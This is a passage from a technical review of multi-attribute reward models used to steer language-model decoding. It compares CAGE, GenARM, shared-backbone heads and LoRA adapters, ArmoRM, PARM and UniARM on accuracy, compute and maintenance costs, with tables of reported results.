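Correlated scores can be double counted even when their spreads are equal. If harmlessness and politeness scores rise and fall together, a weight of 0.3 on each acts like a weight of 0.6 on whatever they share. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) analyse a related case in which several scorers are used to identify the same correct answer. If the scorers' outputs follow a joint normal distribution with mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Each weight depends on how its scorer correlates with all the others, so replacing one scorer can change the best weights for the rest.

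### Coordinating models that conflict

Separately trained reward models can also favour different next tokens. In a weighted sum, if the helpfulness ARM strongly raises a token's score and the harmlessness ARM lowers it by the same amount, the two effects cancel out and the base model's original score remains. CAGE, Chen and colleagues' game between attributes, calculates how strongly each ARM should influence the choice of token, given the influence of the others.

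At each step, CAGE takes the base model's 50 most likely tokens. For attribute $i$ and token $a$, the reward $q_i(a)$ is the ARM's log-probability minus the base model's. CAGE then chooses an incentive $y_i(a)$ between zero and $\alpha_i q_i(a)$. A log-ratio is negative for any token that the ARM considers less likely than the base model does, so an implementation has to shift or clip the rewards before it can apply these limits. The incentives change the base model's probabilities as follows:

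$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(a)\, \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i y_i(a)\Big)$$

Here $\tau$ controls how closely the output follows the base model. For each attribute in turn, an optimiser holds the other attributes' incentives fixed and maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\big(\alpha_i q_i(a) - y_i(a)\big)$$

The first term in the brackets is the benefit when the model chooses token $a$, and the second is the penalty for the incentive. If the other attributes have already made a good token likely, a further incentive adds little benefit but still incurs the penalty. CAGE repeats the calculation until the incentives converge, then picks the token.

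Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting distribution is unique. It maximises the weighted reward minus two penalties, one for departing from the base model and one for making any candidate much less likely than the base model does. Both penalties are proportional to K, the number of attributes, while the preference weights still sum to one. With $\tau$ fixed, going from two attributes to ten would make the penalties five times as large, so adding an attribute probably requires retuning $\tau$.

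| Experiment | GenARM HV | CAGE HV | GenARM MIP | CAGE MIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two attributes, Alpaca-7B | 110.66 | 261.26 | 0.506 | 0.795 |
| Two attributes, Alpaca-65B | 262.23 | 356.32 | 0.722 | 0.828 |
| Three attributes, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 7.17 | 7.26 | 0.684 | 0.723 |

On Alpaca-7B, Chen and colleagues' figures show increases over GenARM of 136% in HV and 57% in MIP, although they describe the gains as more than 200% and more than 150%. Some of the gain may come from stronger steering. Their GenARM baseline adds the ARMs' weighted outputs without amplification, whereas CAGE divides its incentives by $\tau = 0.1$, which makes them ten times as large. A weighted sum of the same strength would be a fairer comparison.

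With three attributes, the overall gain in HV is only about 1%, but results vary widely between combinations. When the weights covered only helpfulness and humour, CAGE raised HV from 1.60 to 2.26. With only harmlessness and humour, it lowered HV by 0.28 and MIP from 0.907 to 0.810. Chen and colleagues suggest that the base model may already be harmless enough for coordination to add little in that case.

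CAGE needs no additional training because it uses GenARM's reward models. However, it took 67.0 seconds per prompt on an A100, compared with 22.3 seconds for GenARM, so the optimiser accounts for about two-thirds of the time. Each round solves one problem per attribute, so this part of the delay should also grow with K. Chen and colleagues expect that starting each calculation from the previous solution would shorten the delay.

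### Replacing the base model

GenARM and CAGE combine probabilities token by token, so existing ARMs can steer a new base model only if it shares their vocabulary. Llama 2 has about 32,000 tokens and Llama 3 about 128,000, so ARMs built for one can't steer the other without a way to translate between the vocabularies.

After such a change, developers would have to retrain all K ARMs from backbones that use the new vocabulary. At 1.6 hours each, ten ARMs would take 16 hours on one A100. Developers can keep the preference labels, which refer to text, not tokens. Best-of-N and segment-level methods avoid the problem if their reward models take ordinary text as input, because each model can split the text with its own tokenizer. *Swiss-Knife* also scores drafts as text, but its reward models are adapters that work only with the backbone they were trained on.

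Even with the same vocabulary, a new base model writes different text, and the reward models may score it less accurately. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where the language model changes during training and moves away from the responses that the reward model was trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the old responses is an inconsistent estimate for the new ones, so more data from the old model would not correct it. The proposed remedy is to retrain the reward model periodically and give more weight to responses that the current model is more likely to write. This improved results in summarisation and chatbot tasks, but it requires the probability that the original model assigned to every training response. A team using a public dataset may not have these probabilities.

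*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead adapts the reward model to the language model's latest responses after each pass of training. The language model improved faster this way than with a fixed reward model. When the base model is frozen, its responses shift all at once when developers replace it, so one round of adaptation might be enough, but neither experiment tested that case.

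A reward model doesn't always lose accuracy when it scores a new language model's answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model with a reward that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The calibration had used none of that model's answers, but the estimates stayed close to the true accuracy over 25,600 samples per run, and their average never exceeded it. However, these tasks had an answer key, and correctness may be easier to judge consistently across models than humour or politeness.

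ARMs may be especially sensitive to new wording. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared ordinary reward models with implicit ones, which derive their scores from a language model's log-probabilities, much as ARMs do. They trained both types from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same data and loss. The implicit models were less accurate than the ordinary ones on paraphrased or translated responses, but did as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code.

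Razin and colleagues trace the difference to what each type learns. An ordinary reward model scores the backbone's internal state, which can be similar for two sentences with the same meaning. Training an implicit model raises the probability of particular tokens, which can leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it. A new base model that phrases the same advice differently could cause a similar problem, although the experiments tested complete responses, not token-by-token steering.

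Developers can check for such a loss before deciding to retrain. They can sample pairs of responses from the new base model, label them for each attribute and count how often each reward model gives the better response a higher score. With 200 pairs, a measured accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Checking ten attributes on the same pairs would take 2,000 labels.

The best weights can also change with the base model. Wang and colleagues combined the scores of four small language models to choose between answers to school mathematics problems. They let each model in turn write the candidate answers and fitted the weights on 200 problems each time.

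| Model writing the answers | Weight on Gemma-3-1B | Weight on Qwen2-1.5B | Weight on Qwen3-0.6B | Weight on Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | −0.04 | 2.55 | 10.2 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | −9.44 | −2.36 | 1.94 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −3.55 | 12.7 | 17.0 | 17.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.65 | 6.81 | 6.12 | 8.82 |

Multiplying all the weights by the same number only makes the choice less random, so it's their proportions that matter. Phi's weight is 13 times Qwen2's when Gemma writes the answers, but only 1.3 times when Phi does. Compared with equal weights, fitted weights raised accuracy for Gemma's answers from 55.5% to at least 60.1%, but made almost no difference for Phi's.

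The only goal in this experiment was correct answers, so the weights could be fitted to it. A preference vector expresses what a user wants, so developers can't replace it with fitted values. They can fit a separate scaling factor for each reward model, but they need human judgements to do this for attributes without an answer key.

### Testing the preference weights

An operator can change the preference vector between requests, but the new combination may produce poor or unsafe answers. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with K.

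Suppose that weights come in steps of 0.1. A preference vector then distributes ten tenths among K attributes, which can happen in

$$\binom{K+9}{10}$$

ways. The table shows how long one A100 would need to generate answers to 1,000 prompts at every point of this grid. It assumes 6.2 hours per preference vector, Chen and colleagues' figure for GenARM with two attributes. The times for larger K are therefore too low, and they exclude scoring the answers.

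| Attributes (K) | Points in the grid | Generation time | Points to retest after retraining one reward model | Points where every weight is above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 2.8 days | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 66 | 17 days | 55 | 36 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 259 days | 715 | 126 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 65 years | 48,620 | 1 |

At K = 10, the grid has 92,378 points, which is too many to test. It is also too coarse, because only one of those points, where each weight is 0.1, uses all ten attributes.

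Researchers test a sample instead. *Swiss-Knife* used seven preference vectors for three attributes: one for each attribute alone, one for each pair in equal parts, and one with all three equal. The same design needs 56 vectors for ten attributes, or about two weeks of generation at the rate above. Chen and colleagues used 31 vectors for three attributes, many with all three weights above zero. Their larger sample let them report each pair separately, which revealed CAGE's loss on harmlessness and humour, while the average over all 31 vectors showed only a gain.

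An operator can also restrict the weights users may choose. If harmlessness must have a weight of at least 0.3, the grid for five attributes shrinks from 1,001 points to 330. A service that offers six fixed settings has only six to test, regardless of K, but it loses much of the flexibility that separate reward models provide.

### Replacing one faulty reward model

The main argument for accepting this upkeep is that each reward model can be fixed independently. If the harmlessness model starts giving high scores to dangerous medical advice, developers need to correct and retrain only that model. Loading the new version can be quick. In *Swiss-Knife*, for example, swapping an adapter takes 0.05 milliseconds.

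Separate scores also make the fault easier to find. If the system logs each model's score for a bad answer, developers can see whether the harmlessness model scored it too high or the other scores outweighed a low harmlessness score. Retraining the harmlessness model would help in the first case, and changing its weight would help in the second. The survey recommends tracking score distributions, disagreement between scorers, and answers with unusually high rewards but weak independent support. With one log per attribute, developers can trace a change in any of these to a particular model.

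During the repair, the operator can reduce the faulty model's weight or restore an earlier version. To measure the value of reducing the weight, Wang and colleagues paired a model that answers questions about images with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could adjust. The answering model alone got 63.4% of the questions right, or 66.1% when it always chose its most likely answer. Following only the reward model gave the same accuracy as the reward model itself. The researchers then fitted the reward model's weight on 200 labelled questions, without allowing negative values. When the reward model's accuracy was 40% or less, about the level of guessing, the weight fell to zero and performance returned to that of the answering model alone. For harmlessness, though, a weight of zero removes a protection, so restoring an earlier version is safer.

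Although the reward models are trained independently, retraining one affects every answer in which its weight is above zero, because its scores may have a new spread or overlap differently with the other models' scores. Retraining one of three models therefore leaves 55 of 66 grid points to retest. The other 11 give the retrained model no weight, so their earlier results still hold. With a unified reward model, retraining to correct one attribute can change the scores for all the others, so all 66 points need new tests.

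## Sharing one backbone through heads or adapters

Developers often build all their reward models from the same pretrained network, so a system with ten attributes may store ten slightly different copies of one backbone. It can instead store a single copy and add a small part for each attribute, either a head, which sits on top of the backbone, or a LoRA adapter, which changes the calculations inside it. Both save memory for weights, but only heads reduce the number of forward passes, so a system that shares one backbone is not necessarily faster.

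### Why heads share a forward pass and adapters don't

To score a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the backbone turns the text into an internal state $h(x,y)$, a list of $d$ numbers at the last token. A linear head multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. With one head $w_i$ per attribute, the scores are

$$r_i(x,y) = w_i^\top h(x,y), \qquad i = 1, \dots, K$$

The internal state is the same for every attribute, so the system computes it once. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, this state has $d = 4{,}096$ dimensions. Each additional head takes 8 KB of memory and 8,192 operations per score, while the backbone uses 16 billion operations per token.

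An adapter works inside the backbone. Where the original network multiplies an input $u$ by a weight matrix $W$, the version for attribute $i$ computes

$$Wu + B_i A_i u$$

with two small matrices $A_i$ and $B_i$. At the first adapted layer, all attributes have the same input $u$. Their outputs differ, however, so the next layer receives K different inputs, and from there on the system must calculate $Wu$ separately for each attribute. The keys and values in the attention layers differ too, so each adapter needs its own key-value cache.

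A rank-16 adapter on every weight matrix in the layers of Llama 3 8B has 42 million parameters, about 0.5% of the backbone. The table below applies these figures to the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter base model serving 32 conversations of 8,192 tokens, with one scoring pass per token.

| Design | Weights per added attribute | Caches per added attribute | Operations per added attribute | Total memory, K = 10 | Total operations per token, K = 10 |
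|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate 8B reward models | 16 GB | 34 GB | 16 billion | 729 GB | 300 billion |
| LoRA adapters on one 8B backbone | 0.08 GB | 34 GB | 16 billion | 586 GB | 301 billion |
| Linear heads on one 8B backbone | 8 KB | none | 8,192 | 276 GB | 156 billion |

Adapters remove the need for nine copies of the backbone, which saves 143 GB after subtracting the adapters' own memory. The caches stay as large as before, and computation rises slightly. With linear heads, ten attributes need practically the same memory and computation as one.

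Developers can also restrict the adapters to the upper layers. If only the last 8 of 32 layers have adapters, all attributes share one pass through the first 24, and scoring ten attributes takes about as much compute as 3.25 full passes. However, each adapter then has fewer layers it can adjust for its attribute.

Linear heads suit best-of-N because each one gives a single score for a finished text. With 16 responses and ten attributes, replacing separate models with heads reduces the total from 4,800 billion to about 2,500 billion operations per delivered token. An ARM is harder to convert because it has to score every token in the vocabulary. With Llama 3's vocabulary, each attribute's output layer would have 525 million parameters and add about 1 billion operations per token, though that is only a fifteenth of a full pass.

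### ArmoRM: linear heads on a frozen backbone

ArmoRM, introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), is the usual example of this design. Its backbone is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that other researchers had already trained as a Bradley–Terry reward model. The linear layer on top has one output per attribute, with 19 in total according to *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for examining the internals of reward models.

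The heads learn from ratings instead of comparisons. Suppose response $j$ has the internal state $h_j$ and a rating $s_{ij}$ on attribute $i$. Regression chooses the head that minimises

$$\sum_j \big(w_i^\top h_j - s_{ij}\big)^2$$

Since the backbone stays frozen, developers can compute each $h_j$ once and save it. ArmoRM's developers did this and then fitted the linear layer on an ordinary CPU. At 8 KB per response, the saved states of 100,000 responses take 0.8 GB. A team that has preference pairs instead of ratings can also use saved states, because for a linear head the Bradley–Terry loss is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' states.

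A frozen backbone also preserves much of the independence of separate models. Developers can add a humour head or refit a faulty harmlessness head without changing the other heads' scores. They still have to retest the weightings that include that head, as they would with a separate model.

To combine the scores, ArmoRM uses a gate, a small network that assigns each attribute a weight $g_i(x)$ based on the prompt. The overall score is

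$$r(x,y) = \sum_i g_i(x)\, r_i(x,y)$$

The gate can give correctness more weight for a programming question than for a poem request. An operator who wants users to choose the weights can ignore the gate and apply a preference vector to the heads' scores. If the heads are linear, the system can combine them before scoring, because $\sum_i \alpha_i w_i^\top h$ equals $\big(\sum_i \alpha_i w_i\big)^\top h$.

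*Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) uses ArmoRM's reward score to rank candidate rewrites during a search, while *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* uses individual heads as separate rewards for five attributes. Because the heads score complete responses, the second method first trains a value function for each attribute to predict the final score from unfinished text. One ArmoRM pass scores a response on all five attributes, so producing the training labels takes little compute. The compute needed for generation depends on the value functions.

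On RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models give the better of two responses a higher score, ArmoRM scored 89.0 overall, ranging from 76.8 on difficult chat examples to 97.3 on reasoning. These results are for the gated total, so they indicate little about how accurately any one head measures its own attribute, which matters more when users set the weights.

Developers who mix ArmoRM with other reward models also have to correct for scale. When *reward-lens* compared better and worse responses, ArmoRM's scores for the two typically differed by 0.02 to 0.10, while those of another 8-billion-parameter reward model differed by 4 to 10. Without normalisation, ArmoRM would have about a hundredth of the other model's influence.

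### Larger heads

A linear head can use only what a weighted sum of the backbone's internal state can extract, while a larger head can do more with the same state. *IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a reward model for questions that reviewers ask about research papers. Experts judged 572 question-paper pairs, yes or no, on three attributes: whether the question took effort, drew on evidence from the paper, and was grounded in the paper's content.

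The backbone is gpt-oss-20b, a frozen language model with 20 billion parameters. The system pools its internal states over the last 50 output tokens into a vector of 2,880 numbers. Each attribute has its own head, a small transformer that splits this vector into segments and predicts yes or no. Training the three heads took less than 30 minutes on one Nvidia L40S. During use they need 300 MB of memory in total, or roughly 100 MB per attribute. The backbone would take 40 GB at 16-bit precision.

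The transformer heads averaged 72% accuracy across the three attributes, compared with 65% for simpler feed-forward heads on the same frozen backbone. Fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b on the task without these heads gave only 37%, a poor baseline because random guesses on yes-or-no labels would be right about half the time.

Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to train a question-writing model, so they did not test whether the reward model can steer generation. Scoring time in this design depends on where the 50 output tokens come from. If the backbone has to generate them before the heads can score a candidate, scoring will take much longer than one pass over existing text.

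### How sharing affects accuracy

Heads add few parameters, but they could be less accurate than models trained separately. The closest comparison comes from ensembles, in which several reward models score the same overall quality and the system averages their scores. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) builds ensembles of three from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model in three ways. If $M$ is the number of parameters in the backbone, $H$ in a head and $A$ in an adapter, an ensemble of $k$ members has the following number of parameters under each method.

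| Ensemble | Parameters | Forward passes per text |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | k(M + H) | k |
| Heads on one backbone | M + kH | 1 |
| Heads and adapters on one backbone | M + kH + kA | k |

In best-of-N with 50 to 200 responses, separate models and adapters gave the highest win rates. Heads alone did worse, but still better than a single reward model. Zhang and colleagues had expected that a shared backbone would make the ensemble members too similar. In reinforcement learning, separate models took too much memory to run, and adapters again did best.

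Similarity matters less when each head measures a different attribute, because the labels already make the heads differ. The ensemble result is therefore only weak evidence for using adapters in multi-attribute systems. A practical finding from the same experiments applies better to these systems. Adapters worked poorly on a backbone that had never learned to predict rewards, so Zhang and colleagues first trained the whole backbone with several heads on one dataset, then trained the adapters on another.

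If developers train the backbone together with the heads, the attributes can interfere with one another. Each of the K losses has a gradient, which determines how the shared weights should change to predict that attribute better, and each training step adds these gradients together. When the gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness point in opposite directions, the step favours the attribute with the larger gradient. An attribute with few labels, or with a loss on a smaller scale, can then lose accuracy even though its own head keeps improving.

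Two experiments tested joint training, and neither found such a loss. When Sharma and colleagues trained the backbone as well as their transformer heads, average accuracy rose from 72% to 73% and did not fall on any of the three attributes. With only 572 labelled pairs in total, the difference is too small to interpret.

*Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models, each with a 7-billion-parameter backbone, to score answers to questions about images. GPT-4o supplied ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, along with weights that depended on the question. The sequential version trained two heads on the ratings, froze them, and then trained a small network to combine their scores. The joint version trained the two attribute scores and the weighted total together. The table shows how often each version ranked two answers correctly when their labelled scores differed by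 at least 2.

| Reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | – | – | 79.1% |
| Two heads, trained in sequence | 92.6% | 87.9% | 85.5% |
| Two heads, trained jointly | 94.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

Joint training improved both attributes. The large gain on the weighted total is harder to interpret because the combining network in the sequential version received only the two scores and not the question, which the correct weights depended on. Both versions also share a backbone between helpfulness and harmlessness, so the experiment doesn't show how accurately each attribute would be scored with its own backbone.

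Wen and colleagues also argue from theory that joint training gives lower error. They treat training as maximum-likelihood estimation and extend an earlier result about errors in the limit of large datasets. Their conclusion is plausible when labels for one attribute help the model learn another, but it gives less assurance about a small backbone with ten attributes, some of which have few labels.

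Developers can measure interference directly by training one adapter per attribute and comparing its accuracy at ranking held-out pairs with that of the corresponding head. If a head is much less accurate, they can use the adapter for that attribute instead. This adds one pass, while the remaining heads continue to share a single pass.

Joint training also brings back a maintenance problem of unified reward models. If developers update the backbone to correct harmlessness scores, the internal state changes for every head, so they have to retest every weighting.

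### What adapters cost in Swiss-Knife

*Swiss-Knife* shows how much time adapters can take. Its three reward models are LoRA adapters on one 7-billion-parameter backbone, and they score the seven drafts that a 3-billion-parameter model writes at each step. Each score compares the probabilities of the draft's tokens with and without the adapter:

$$r_i(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{L} \sum_{t=1}^{L} \big[\log \pi_i(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{backbone}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

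The system runs the backbone once with each adapter active and once with none, and all attributes can share the pass without an adapter. Each of the K adapters processes N drafts of L tokens, so *Swiss-Knife* gives the scoring computation as $O(NKL)$, which doubles when the number of attributes, drafts or tokens doubles.

The 0.05 milliseconds that an adapter swap takes are easy to mistake for the cost of scoring. The measured speeds give a different picture.

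| Configuration | Tokens per second | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone, no steering | 24.5 | 0.041 |
| One adapter | 4.83 | 0.207 |
| Three adapters | 2.13 | 0.469 |

Going from one adapter to three adds 0.262 seconds per token, or about 0.13 seconds per adapter. The remaining 0.08 seconds cover drafting, selection and any shared work. If the delay grows linearly, ten adapters would take 1.39 seconds per token, and a 500-token answer would take over 11 minutes, compared with 20 seconds without steering. This estimate assumes that the one-adapter run also used seven drafts. *Swiss-Knife* used eleven in its separate single-attribute tests. If the one-adapter run did too, each extra adapter would add more than 0.13 seconds per token at seven drafts.

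Much of this 130-millisecond delay probably comes from the software. Scoring seven drafts with one adapter takes 98 billion operations per delivered token, which an H100 can do in about 0.25 milliseconds at the rate used earlier. Reading the backbone's weights once takes about 4 milliseconds. The much longer delay suggests that the system scores drafts one at a time, reprocesses earlier text for each draft, or both. A better implementation might be much faster with the same adapters.

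The steered answers had an average balanced score of 0.797 across all prompts and preference vectors, compared with 0.750 for the frozen backbone. Steering with a single attribute was enough for most of this gain. The score averaged 0.788 when one attribute had all the weight and 0.800 when all three had equal weight. This difference of 0.012 is smaller than the unsteered backbone's variation of 0.030 between runs. In this experiment, adding two more adapters more than halved the speed without clearly improving the balanced score.

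### Running several adapters in one batch

*Swiss-Knife* switches between its adapters, but serving software can run several at once. Punica and S-LoRA, two systems from 2023, do this for providers that host many fine-tuned versions of the same language model. Without special support, a server has to process requests for different adapters in separate batches.

Punica and S-LoRA put these requests in the same batch. At each layer, the server calculates $Wu$ for all of them in one operation. A specialised routine then finds each request's matrices $A_i$ and $B_i$ and adds $B_i A_i u$. S-LoRA also keeps idle adapters in main memory and loads them on demand. Later serving software, including the widely used open-source server vLLM, supports this kind of batching.

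A scoring system can place K copies of the same text in a batch, each with a different adapter. The accelerator then reads the shared weights once instead of K times, as in MATO. With ten adapters on an 8-billion-parameter backbone and 8,192 tokens of text, an H100 needs about 8 milliseconds per step to read the weights, adapters and caches. Running the adapters one after another would take about 51 milliseconds.

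Batching reduces memory reads but not arithmetic. Ten adapters still perform about 160 billion operations per token, so they slow a busy server almost as much as ten separate models do. Each copy of the text also needs its own cache. Merging an adapter into the backbone's weights avoids the extra multiplications but prevents batching it with the others, because $W$ then differs between attributes.

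Activated LoRA, a variant that IBM researchers proposed in 2025, lets adapters share one cache for the earlier part of a text. It applies each adapter only to tokens after a chosen point, so the keys and values before that point are the same for every adapter. A scoring system could process a finished response once and then run each adapter over a short closing instruction to give a score. Developers would have to check how accurate these scores are, since the adapter can't change how the backbone processes the response itself.

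### Heads on the base model

The base model already computes an internal state for every token it generates, so a head that uses this state needs no separate backbone. *SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) introduced such a head to make language models follow system prompts, the instructions an operator gives a model before the conversation starts.

SyRuP keeps the base model's internal states for the system prompt in memory. At each step, the head uses attention to find the parts of the system prompt that matter for the text so far. It combines them with the current state into a new vector $z_t$ and scores each possible next token $v$ as

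$$r_t(v) = z_t^\top e_v$$

where $e_v$ is the vector that the base model's own output layer uses for that token. This avoids the extra output layer with hundreds of millions of parameters that a new next-token head would otherwise need. Kim and colleagues trained the head on about 65,000 preference pairs with a Bradley–Terry loss and left the base model frozen.

The full method adds a second signal by running the base model again with a neutral system prompt and measuring how much the real system prompt raises or lowers each token's score. It then chooses among the base model's ten most likely tokens, using the model's original scores and both signals. The table compares the method's parts on a 1.5-billion-parameter base model, with GPT-4o mini rating the answers from 1 to 5.

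| Method | Time per token (ms) | Peak memory (GB) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24.4 | 2.9 | 3.25 |
| Reward head only | 25.5 | 3.1 | 3.43 |
| Second signal only | 49.1 | 3.0 | 3.68 |
| Full SyRuP | 53.0 | 3.1 | 3.95 |
| GenARM | 68.2 | 6.4 | 3.74 |

SyRuP's head adds only 1.1 milliseconds per token, compared with about 44 for GenARM's reward model. But the head alone produces only about a quarter of the full method's improvement and scores lower than GenARM. The full method gets higher ratings than GenARM, though its additional pass makes it take 2.18 times as long as the base model.

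GenARM could probably use less memory than it did in this comparison. Its reward model is a LoRA adapter on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the peak of 6.4 GB suggests that the software loaded a second copy of the weights. Sharing one copy would save about 3 GB, but GenARM would still need the extra forward pass.

SyRuP has one head for everything a system prompt may ask for, so the experiment doesn't test K heads. Ten such heads, one per attribute, would take about 11 milliseconds per token on this base model if their delays added up. Larger base models need larger heads. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, whose internal state has 8,192 numbers, the attention matrices of one head would take about 0.4 GB, still far less than the 16 GB of a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model.

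Sharing a backbone ties the heads to one base model. The numbers in an internal state have no fixed meaning across models, and even fine-tuning the same model can shift them. Kim and colleagues trained a new head for each of the four base models they tested, whereas developers can often reuse separate reward models across base models.

Developers who replace the base model would have to retrain all K heads and run every labelled response through the new model. For 65,000 pairs of responses, with 500 tokens for each prompt and response combined, one pass through a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 6 hours of accelerator time at 400 trillion operations per second. Ten attributes with separate datasets of that size would take about 63 hours. The design also requires access to the base model's internal states, so it can't be used with models whose providers expose only text and token probabilities.

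## Training one reward model that takes the preference weights as input

Adapters need a forward pass for each attribute, and linear heads give only one score per text. A unified reward model avoids both limits by taking the preference vector as input and scoring every possible next token in one pass. PARM, which Lin and colleagues introduced, and UniARM are both unified autoregressive reward models (ARMs). They differ in how the preference vector changes their internal calculations.

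### How PARM builds the preference vector into its weights

PARM freezes a pretrained language model and adds a modified LoRA adapter. An ordinary adapter adds the product $BA$ to a frozen weight matrix $\theta_0$. PARM puts a small matrix between the two factors:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_0 + s\,B\,W(\alpha)\,A$$

If $\theta_0$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns and the adapter has rank $r$, then $B$ is $m \times r$, $A$ is $r \times n$ and $W$ is $r \times r$. The scaling factor $s$ is fixed. Only $W$ depends on the preference vector $\alpha$, so PARM has to derive very few numbers from $\alpha$. At rank 8, $W$ has 64 entries, while $B$ and $A$ together have 65,536 for a 4096 × 4096 matrix.

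PARM then splits the update into a shared part and a preference-dependent part:

$$B\,W(\alpha)\,A = B_1 W_1 A_1 + B_2 W_2(\alpha) A_2$$

The first term is the same for every preference vector and can learn whatever the attributes have in common. The second changes with $\alpha$. A linear layer produces $W_2(\alpha)$, which amounts to learning one small matrix $M_i$ for each attribute and taking their weighted average:

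$$W_2(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i M_i$$

If an entry is 2.0 in the helpfulness matrix and −1.0 in the harmlessness matrix, the preference vector (0.8, 0.2) gives a combined entry of 0.8 × 2.0 − 0.2 × 1.0 = 1.4. With two attributes, the adjusted weights therefore move along a straight line as the preference changes, but the scores need not change linearly, because the network's layers are non-linear.

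*Panacea* (2024) had used a more restricted version of this idea to fine-tune the language model. Its middle matrix is diagonal, with one entry reserved for each attribute's weight. Lin and colleagues argue that a full middle matrix is more expressive. They prove that for fixed $B$ and $A$ of rank $r$, a full matrix lets the update vary in $r^2$ independent directions, compared with $r$ for a diagonal matrix (16 instead of 4 at rank 4).

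PARM's advantage is that it uses one pair of large matrices for all preference vectors. For any single vector, $W(\alpha)A$ is an $r \times n$ matrix, so an ordinary adapter of the same rank could produce the same update.

### What the model learns from random preference vectors

At each training step, PARM samples a preference vector, computes $\theta(\alpha)$ and draws a batch of preference pairs for each attribute. It calculates the usual ARM loss on each batch, multiplies the losses by the preference weights and adds them up:

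$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i\, \ell\big(\pi_{\theta(\alpha)}, \mathcal{D}_i\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_i$ is the dataset for attribute $i$. The step then updates the adapter but not the backbone. Training uses many different combinations of preference weights, so the learned values of $B$, $A$, $W_1$ and the $M_i$ must work for all of them.

Suppose annotators judge response 1 more helpful and response 2 more harmless, and the sampled vector gives helpfulness 0.7 and harmlessness 0.3. If $q$ is the probability that the model assigns to response 1 being better, the loss on this pair is

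$$-0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln (1-q)$$

which is smallest at $q = 0.7$. In general, if a share $p_i$ of annotators would prefer response 1 on attribute $i$, and every attribute has labels for the same kind of pairs, the best value is $q = \sum_i \alpha_i p_i$.

The unified model's target differs from GenARM's weighted sum of rewards. If 90% of annotators find a response more helpful than the alternative but only 1% find it more harmless, and the two attributes have equal weights, the unified model's target is the average of the two probabilities, 0.455. GenARM would instead average the rewards from its separate models. If those models were perfectly trained, their rewards would correspond to log-odds of 2.20 and −4.60, which average to −1.20, or a probability of 0.23.

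Averaging probabilities prevents an attribute from dominating just because its scores have a larger spread. But it also penalizes an extremely harmful response hardly more than one that annotators consistently judge slightly worse than the alternative. These conclusions follow from the loss function and assume plenty of data, and neither paper measures the effect.

During generation, the system computes $\theta(\alpha)$ once for the user's preference vector and combines two sets of log-probabilities at each token:

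$$\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \frac{1}{\beta} \log \pi_{\theta(\alpha)}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \text{constant}$$

The reward model takes the preference weights as input, whereas GenARM's rule applies them outside its reward models. The only setting left outside the reward model is $\beta$, which controls the overall strength of the steering.

### Fewer parameters, and fewer passes

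For an $m \times n$ matrix, PARM learns

$$(m+n)(r_1+r_2) + r_1^2 + K r_2^2$$

parameters, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the ranks of the shared and preference-dependent parts. With a 4096 × 4096 matrix, both ranks at 4 and three attributes, this is 65,536 + 16 + 48 = 65,600. Three ordinary rank-8 adapters have 196,608. An additional attribute adds only 16 parameters to PARM, but a separate adapter would add 65,536.

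Lin and colleagues adapt the query, key and value matrices in each attention layer. A 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers has 96 such matrices, so PARM has about 6.3 million trainable parameters, compared with 18.9 million for three adapters. At 16-bit precision, this saves 25 MB, less than 0.2% of the backbone's 14 GB.

The reduction in forward passes matters much more. At each token, the system runs the base model and one reward model, whatever the value of K, and needs a key-value cache for each model. In the earlier example with a 70-billion-parameter base model, this takes about half the operations and two-fifths of the memory that a system with ten separate reward models needs.

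### How UniARM scales and shifts shared features

*UniARM* criticises PARM for keeping separate parameter matrices $M_i$ for each attribute. It argues that the shared part may not capture everything the attributes have in common, and that the preference-dependent part may not isolate what is specific to each. Features for helpfulness and harmlessness could then become mixed, which *UniARM* calls feature entanglement, and changing one weight would have unintended effects on the other attribute.

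UniARM instead extracts one set of features and uses the preference vector only to adjust them. For an input $h$, an adapted layer first computes

$$h' = (W_{\text{base}} + B_1 W_1 A_1)\,h$$

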